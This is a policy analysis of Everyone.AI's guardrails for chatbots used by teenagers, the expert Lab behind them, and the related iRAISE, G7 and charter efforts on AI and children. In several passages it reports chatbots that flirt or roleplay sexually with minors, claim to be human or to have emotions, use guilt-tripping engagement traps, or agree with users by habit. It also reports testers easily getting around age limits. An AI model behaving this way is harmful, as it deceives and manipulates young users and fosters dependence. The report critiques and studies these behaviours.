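After the Lab, the team settled on three revised families of cues. Anthropomorphic cues are now signals that the chatbot is a person. Interactional cues concern how it conducts the conversation from moment to moment. Cerioli's examples at the OpenAI event were copying the user's way of talking, using its own name and making jokes. Relational cues are explicit statements about the relationship, such as "I'm your friend". The two versions may confuse readers because the abstract of *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Cerioli, 2026) on the Paris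 Peace Forum's website uses the revised names, while the conclusion of the full report still uses the draft ones.

Both versions classify what the chatbot does. *From Reliance to Overreliance* also includes codes for the user's behavior, such as letting an AI decide what one's feelings mean or getting upset when it departs from its usual persona. Researchers would need both kinds of measure to find out which cues matter, because they would have to strengthen a cue and check whether users then show more of these signs. Everyone.AI has not published such a test.

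### Seven guardrails for users under 18

Participants agreed that seven limits should apply immediately. Neugnot-Cerioli's general reason is that the potential harm is high, while the benefits are weak or available in other ways. She gives more specific reasons throughout the report.

- Chatbots should not be sexual or romantic with minors, even in roleplay. She gives little separate argument for this beyond her concern about simulated intimacy that resembles real care. Companies have not always drawn this line themselves. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, cite a report that Meta's internal guidelines allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children.
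- They should not encourage over-reliance or exclusivity, for instance by claiming that only they understand the user. Such claims can draw a teenager away from people who could help.
- They should not be ambiguous about being non-human, which rules out implying that they are sentient or can have a human relationship. Users lose sight of this during a conversation, so Neugnot-Cerioli wants it to stay clear throughout, not just in the terms of service.
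- They should not be hyper-agreeable by default. Constant approval discourages self-reflection and takes the place of feedback that a teenager would otherwise get from other people.
- They should be cautious when they know little about the situation, because good judgement depends on the missing facts. A chatbot that has read two lines about a quarrel doesn't know who started it.
- They should respond to self-harm and similar disclosures with a structured deflection and a clear route to human help. A long, intimate conversation could deepen reliance on the chatbot when the teenager most needs a person. Neugnot-Cerioli cites an evaluation of consumer chatbots by Brewster and colleagues, who found inconsistent safeguards when adolescents described health crises.
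- They should not use engagement traps, meaning language or design that discourages leaving or encourages habitual, relationship-like use. Neugnot-Cerioli does not want companies to treat a child's time as a measure of success. The guilt-tripping goodbyes of some companion apps clearly break this rule.

The rules on romance and exclusivity are the easiest to apply, because a single reply can break them. The rule against hyper-agreeableness is much harder to apply, because agreeing with a teenager is often correct and the guardrail prohibits only a "systematic" habit. Detecting that habit requires looking at more than one reply and deciding how much agreement is too much. The caution rule is also unclear, because Neugnot-Cerioli doesn't specify whether a cautious chatbot should ask a question, give general advice or decline to judge. The model reply about the jealous friend arguably breaks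 this rule.

Deflection is also risky because a teenager who has just told a chatbot about self-harm may take a hotline number and a change of subject as a rejection. The parents and experts whom Yu and colleagues interviewed preferred "soft stops" to abrupt refusals in risky conversations. The guardrail allows soft stops, but a company could also satisfy its wording with a very cold reply.

### What the Lab left open

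Participants could not agree on how much empathy a chatbot should express. Warmth may encourage a teenager to seek help, but it may also increase dependence. They were also unsure about phrases like "I want to help", which imply an intention but are hard to avoid in ordinary English. This affects the guardrail on ambiguity, because a strict reading of "implied sentience" would ban many polite sentences.

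A dragon in a story can reasonably say that its wings hurt, and few teenagers would be misled, but a character that a lonely 14-year-old talks to every night is less clearly fictional. The Lab left open how to treat claims of physical sensation in such cases, and whether companion chatbots and interactive characters should follow the same rules as everything else.

It was also undecided whether the rules should apply only to products for teenagers or also to general-purpose chatbots that teenagers use in private. This gap is surprising because Neugnot-Cerioli argues that the pattern of interaction matters more than the product's label. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *AI Chatbots* (2026) also treats companionship as something people use chatbots for, a definition that can include general-purpose products.

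Participants wanted protections to vary with a child's stage of development, but did not agree on what to call this because the term "age-appropriate" has political and legal implications. The companies' question about limiting conversation length also went unanswered. Neugnot-Cerioli says her approach cannot fully address it, but she hopes chatbots with less emotional pull will make such limits less necessary.

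The answers to many of these questions depend on context. A maths tutor should ask a pupil what they didn't understand, but Cerioli said at the OpenAI event that the same proactivity may be unwelcome when a child is in distress. Separate settings for learning and emotional support would help if the chatbot could tell which one to use, but a teenager who asks for help with an essay about loneliness may want either.

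### How much the agreement is worth

Neugnot-Cerioli acknowledges that expert agreement doesn't prove anything about long-term outcomes, but argues that companies are making these decisions now, while long-term studies will take years. That is a good reason to adopt rules with little downside, such as the one against romance, but a weaker reason to restrict warmth, which might help some teenagers. The Lab was probably right to leave the question of warmth open.

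The more serious limitation is that participants wrote the replies themselves, imitating chatbots with more or fewer restrictions. Neugnot-Cerioli acknowledges that the intensity levels may not match those of real products. The Lab could show that experts dislike it when a chatbot invents a childhood for itself, but it could not measure how often teenagers encounter such replies.

Yu and colleagues chose eight excerpts from 253 Character.AI chat logs donated by 11 people aged 13 to 21. They ran five pilot interviews, then interviewed eight parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology. Each interviewee reviewed up to four excerpts in an interview that typically lasted two to three hours.

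Parents tended to rate a conversation as high-risk as soon as suicide or flirtation came up. The experts looked for patterns, such as repeated references to self-harm or sustained dependence. They wanted the system to alert others only in a crisis, while parents wanted broader oversight. Both groups also considered the young person's maturity, the apparent age of the AI character, and whether the user or the chatbot led the conversation.

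This supports Everyone.AI's emphasis on patterns, and it comes from people who had read what chatbots actually said to young users. It also reveals a weakness in the Lab's main exercise, because one reply to one message can't show a pattern. Parents, whom the Lab did not set out to represent, might well have wanted stricter rules for single events. But the study was small, some of its experts may have had only a relevant degree, and it too collected opinions rather than measuring outcomes.

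*Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) falls somewhere in between. The researchers wrote messages for 12 risky situations, sent them to models through the comparison site LMArena, and showed child-safety experts two replies to each. The replies were real, but each answered a single invented message, and the researchers sometimes resubmitted a message until the replies differed enough. Everyone.AI could have added a similar comparison to the Lab with fairly little effort.

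### The missing rating framework

Neugnot-Cerioli promises a second publication on emotional reliance, with full definitions of the cues, descriptions of each intensity level, a standard set of scenarios and a method for experts to rate replies. Searches of the web, research archives and news up to early December 2026 found neither this publication nor any scores of real products. In June, iRAISE released a report that maps the benefits and risks of generative AI for children aged 0 to 17, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *Protecting Children in the Age of AI* (2026).

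In OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026), Cerioli says that Everyone.AI has written an "initial behavioral policy" on risks such as exclusivity and overreliance. The text of that policy was not found either. At the OpenAI event three months later, she said that the team had identified 15 behaviours in the three revised families and could now rate models on them. She said that experts had set thresholds at which each behaviour moves from appropriate to high-risk, with "strong consensus" among them, but she gave no figures for that consensus and no model scores.

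Other researchers have shown that parts of this are feasible. In *Multi-turn evaluation of anthropomorphic behaviours in large language models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) built an automated test that tracks 14 human-like behaviours over several turns of conversation. According to Neugnot-Cerioli, its results correlate reliably with people's judgements of how human-like a chatbot feels. The test helps measure the cues but doesn't establish what level of them is too high for a 14-year-old.

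Everyone.AI's thresholds are meant to answer that question, but they are not public. On the sidelines of an AI summit in India in early 2026, Adrien Abécassis of the Paris Peace Forum called for auditable metrics, according to the Forum's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Until Everyone.AI publishes its definitions and thresholds, an outside auditor can't apply them, and a company that disagrees with one can't challenge the reasoning behind it. The child-safety benchmark KORA is more open. According to KORA's *We evaluated the AI apps kids use*, its leaderboard, app scorecards, test conversations and full methodology are all public, and a low score indicates a risk but doesn't prove that an app has harmed a particular child.

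## What Everyone.AI asks of companies, governments and researchers (2025–2026)

Everyone.AI cannot force a company to adopt its thresholds. It exerts influence mainly through a coalition it leads with the Paris Peace Forum, which brings governments, companies and nonprofits together on international problems. The two launched the coalition at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. According to the Paris Peace Forum (2025), the first members included nine governments, seven companies (among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic) and 18 nonprofits and other groups. The announcement lists Renard and Cerioli among eight experts but doesn't quote Renard.

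The founding call to action is on the Paris Peace Forum's *iRAISE (International Research-driven Alliance for AI Serving Every child)* page, under the name the coalition later took. Members commit to principles such as privacy and age-appropriate design, and to objectives that include long-term studies and shared guidelines for judging AI products. The call sets no deadlines or penalties, which probably made it easier to sign. It also warns that chatbots that mimic human relationships could lead to "unhealthy attachments to AI agents". Everyone.AI narrowed its own work to that problem months later.

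When Everyone.AI took its approach to the Paris Peace Forum in October 2025, its guiding question was "What does AI owe children?", according to the Joan Ganz Cooney Center, a member of the coalition. Neugnot-Cerioli asks the same question about adolescents in her 2026 report. Because a chatbot can't have obligations, the question in practice is what developers owe young people, and it puts the duty on developers before parents.

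### The road to the G7

In February 2026, at the AI summit in India, France's AI minister, Anne Le Hénanff, invited scientists to contribute to the country's G7 work on AI and children, according to the Paris Peace Forum. iRAISE responded with a report on the benefits and risks of generative AI. Cerioli led it with Daniel Hipp of the research nonprofit Children and Screens, and iRAISE scheduled its launch for a webinar on 21 May, according to Children and Screens' *Shaping GenAI’s Impact on Child Development* (2026). Children and Screens' *Mapping of GenAI impacts on child development* says that dozens of experts, including Livingstone, endorsed the report.

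iRAISE presented the report in Paris on 15 June, shortly before the G7 leaders' summit. The event listing, *G7, AI and Children* (2026), includes two French government speakers and a panel with OpenAI, Google and UNICEF, moderated by Seret. OpenAI held its own event in Paris the same day with Cerioli; Clara Chappaz, the French ambassador for AI; and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer.

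The report calls on G7 countries to adapt AI policy to the stages of child development, according to the Paris Peace Forum. At the OpenAI event, Cerioli recommended at least four age bands: under 3, under 6, under 13 and under 18. She compared this to films, saying she would watch *Jurassic Park* with her 13-year-old but not with a three-year-old. She wants the bands to cover how a chatbot behaves as well as what content it shows. This is an improvement on treating everyone under 18 alike, though the third band still groups children who are learning to read with those starting secondary school.

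It is unclear how much of this reached the G7. In May, before the event in Paris, the G7's digital ministers (2026) agreed on common principles for protecting minors' physical, mental and cognitive wellbeing online. Digital Watch's *G7 agrees on the first common principles on protecting children online* reports that these principles cover AI chatbots.

### The charter of November 2026

The charter on AI and children came from a different coalition with a similar purpose. UNICEF's *Coalition launched to advance children's rights in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) says this coalition launched in Geneva on 7 July. Governments lead it, and the French Foreign Ministry's *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection* (2026) names France, Spain and Kenya as chairs of the launch and lists 18 member states, of which only France and Bulgaria are also on iRAISE's list.

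The *Charte d’engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026), from the French president's office, places the charter under this state-led coalition. The charter has a preamble, common principles and a joint commitment to independent research, plus annexes on how to organise the research, evaluate AI and report results. According to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*, research teams keep control of their conclusions, and findings will be published even if negative or inconclusive. OpenAI signed the charter and pledged $2 million to the coalition's research network to develop shared tools for measuring risks and benefits.

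The full list of signatories is less clear. Loupia's *Chatbots, jouets connectés* (2026) reported that morning that OpenAI and Anthropic were both due to commit to the charter, but no confirmation from Anthropic turned up. The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026) reports that dozens of countries signed a declaration, which may be the charter or a separate text for governments. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral also signed the Paris Call for AI Safety, which the French group CeSIA says lacks teeth. That text concerns shutdown mechanisms for AI, so CeSIA's criticism doesn't apply to the children's charter.

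It is plausible that Everyone.AI had some influence on the charter, because the Paris Peace Forum said in June that iRAISE's work would feed into the November discussions, and the Forum hosts the charter's English text on its website. But OpenAI's announcement mentions neither Everyone.AI nor iRAISE, and no public evidence was found that either drafted or signed the charter.

According to the Élysée's *9ème édition du Forum de Paris sur la Paix* (2026), participants in the Forum's childhood summit committed to ensuring that AI tools "intended for children" are tested and evaluated first. If companies take those words literally, the commitment won't cover a general-purpose chatbot that teenagers use as a confidant, a gap that iRAISE's own Lab also left open.

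### The research it wants

The coalition has asked for long-term studies since its founding call to action. *What we still don’t know about AI and children’s relationships*, a Brookings Institution commentary (Shah and Murphy-Reuter, 2026), illustrates the need with an AI-enabled stuffed toy that two children, aged five and six, named Gremmy. They put it to bed and talked to it throughout the day. When its battery ran low, it told a child to find a charger but didn't suggest asking an adult, and the five-year-old began searching the house.

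Shah and Murphy-Reuter write that only 5.26% of published research explored how AI affects relationship formation and attachment. The figure comes from a review by the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital of more than 30 policy briefs, white papers and reports, and would fit two documents out of 38. It therefore reflects what organisations have written about and is little guide to how many experiments exist. Their broader point still stands, because nobody has followed children for long enough to see how attachment to a chatbot forms and changes. They call for such studies, and for research on which design features strengthen human relationships instead of replacing them.

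Everyone.AI next plans to hold a second iRAISE Lab, this one on independent and critical thinking. Cerioli said in June that it would take place in the autumn. Everyone.AI also offers a rating framework for shared evaluation protocols, but has not yet published it. A common test would let researchers compare companies, and compare models from one year to the next.

Chappaz made the clearest request for data at the OpenAI event, where she said she wanted scientists to have access to the data they need. Her other hopes for the coming year were a default child mode with age verification, company support for researchers, and evaluation of models before children use them. By November, OpenAI had pledged money for research, and participants in the childhood summit had committed to testing in advance. OpenAI didn't mention access to its data in its announcement.

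Lehane's remarks showed why that access matters. He said that, according to OpenAI's data, about 90% of its users aged 13 to 18 use its products for learning in a given week, but he gave no figure for how many confide in them. A company that holds all the data can choose which numbers to publish, and outside researchers can't check them.

Cerioli also wants to involve young people much earlier, since adults may not think to ask about the risks young people face. Her example is the surveys that left out companionship. In June, iRAISE published a manifesto by 95 young people from 19 countries. They wrote that safeguards cannot be left "solely to the companies developing these tools", or to adults who did not grow up with AI, according to AFP's *Campaigners urge G7 chiefs to protect children from AI risks* (2026). The state-led coalition goes further on paper. It treats children's involvement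 in design and oversight as a legal obligation under their right to be heard, according to UN News (2026).

A manifesto gives teenagers far less influence than a vote on where to set the thresholds. If they had real influence, they might also make choices that Everyone.AI doesn't like, since most of the adolescents in the experiment by Kim and colleagues preferred the chatbot that claimed to care.

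### Why it wants rules before the studies

Cerioli argues that researchers can anticipate a problem before they have direct evidence of it. She said at the OpenAI event that the experts who predicted emotional reliance lacked "the perfect evidence on AI in children" but had research on how adolescents develop and how people form attachments and parasocial relationships. She also pointed out that a model may behave very differently three months from now. Chappaz argued that governments couldn't wait another 15 years, as they had with social media.

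Use is growing quickly. Among British 13-to-18-year-olds who use generative AI, the share who use it weekly rose from 31.1% to 45.6% in one year, according to figures from the iRAISE report that the Paris Peace Forum highlights. A ten-year study started today would mostly describe chatbots that no longer existed by the time it ended.

But the experts' prediction has come true only in part. Many teenagers now confide in chatbots, but nobody has shown that this harms them on the scale the experts feared. The month-long trials so far involved adults and found growing attachment without much measurable harm. Anyone setting a threshold also has to decide whether a phrase like "I'm here with you" goes too far, and general knowledge about adolescence isn't enough to decide that. Chatbots also change so quickly that a threshold suited to today's may become outdated as fast as a study of them.

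Interim rules could make the missing evidence harder to get. If every company made its chatbot less warm for teenagers in the same month, researchers would have no comparison group. A company could avoid this by first introducing the change for a random half of its teenage users and publishing the results. Regulators should also decide in advance what findings would lead them to loosen disputed limits, such as those on warmth, because otherwise these interim limits will probably become permanent.

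Social media offers another reason to act early. Canada and Britain are banning under-16s from it, following Australia and Indonesia, according to AFP. These governments let a problem grow for years and then chose a very blunt measure. Setting modest limits now might make a similar ban on chatbots less likely, which would matter to any teenager who benefits from them.

### Limit the chatbot or bar the teenager?

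Everyone.AI's guardrails assume that teenagers will keep using chatbots and that developers should change how the chatbots behave. Common Sense Media, by contrast, wants no social AI companions for anyone under 18. Its report *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) describes tests of Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and others, run with a mental health lab at Stanford. Testers easily got around age limits and obtained sexual roleplay. The chatbots also routinely claimed to be real or to have emotions, despite disclaimers.

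Macron has gone further than either, at least in tone. He told *Les Echos* in November 2026 that if certain uses of AI pose a risk to children, they should be banned, as Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026) reports. Taken literally, this would ban almost everything, since every use carries some risk, but his focus on uses also allows for a narrower law that bans romantic roleplay with minors and leaves the chatbot available. Such a law would give legal force to something close to one of Everyone.AI's guardrails.

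Everyone.AI and Common Sense Media are also closer than they appear. Common Sense Media belongs to iRAISE and also wants scrutiny of manipulation and emotional dependency, beyond the topics a chatbot will discuss. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, said children should stay off these products "until there are stronger safeguards", which leaves room for a safer product later. A companion app that obeyed all seven guardrails could not flirt with teenagers, claim a human relationship with them or coax them to stay, so it would have little left to sell as a companion. Both positions would therefore have nearly the same effect on today's companion apps.

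The two approaches differ most over general-purpose chatbots, which a ban on companion products would not cover unless regulators also counted companion-like features. They would also differ if someone built a demonstrably safe companion. Common Sense Media's recommendation makes no exception for such a product, although Vasan's comment suggests there could be one. On current evidence, combining a ban on the worst companion apps with behavioural limits on general chatbots seems more sensible than relying on either alone.

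All of these policies require knowing which users are minors. Common Sense Media wants companies to do more than ask users their age. Chappaz said that French children open their first social media account at eight on average, although the platforms' minimum age is 13. A company could avoid age checks by applying the guardrails to everybody, but many adults would object to losing features to protect children.

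### Working with the companies it wants to change

In the Paris Peace Forum's *Safeguarding child development in the AI era*, Everyone.AI describes its guidelines as a way to advise companies and policymakers. The nonprofit has no legal powers, but companies in its coalition make some of the chatbots that teenagers use most, so it can achieve a lot if a single product team changes a default setting. The coalition's published list of companies doesn't include Meta, Character.AI or Replika, so the coalition reaches the makers of ChatGPT and Gemini better than the makers of purpose-built companion chatbots.

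OpenAI's stated positions have moved close to Everyone.AI's on several points. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* called for independent audits, annual risk assessments and AI that supports real-world relationships instead of replacing them. It also proposed an international youth AI safety institute. That month, however, AFP described American tech giants as hostile to any regulation. Leanda Barrington-Leach, who runs the children's rights group 5Rights, told AFP that companies rarely oppose child safeguards openly because "it looks very bad for them". Their public support is therefore weak evidence of which specific legal requirements they will accept.

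Cerioli and Lehane also differed on substance during their panel. Lehane listed regular reminders that the chatbot is an AI as one of OpenAI's five basic protections. Cerioli had just read out a chatbot's affectionate reply to a teenager that included such a reminder, so OpenAI could meet its own standard on reminders without meeting Cerioli's.

Everyone.AI has a conflict of interest because it needs the goodwill of companies it ought to criticise. Cerioli couldn't recall which model had produced that reply, so nobody at the event, which OpenAI hosted, had to answer for it. Common Sense Media, by contrast, names the products it tests. Some campaigners want obligations instead of cooperation. Respect for children's rights must become "a condition of doing business", according to a statement published by Save the Children that also involves 5Rights.

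No public list of Everyone.AI's funders was found, so it is unclear whether any AI company funds it. OpenAI's $2 million is for the state-led coalition's research network, and the announcement names no recipients. Outside funding is common in this field. For example, the OpenAI Foundation supports Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, and Common Sense Media still holds the stricter position on companions. Everyone.AI could answer most of the doubts by naming its funders and the companies that took part in the Lab.
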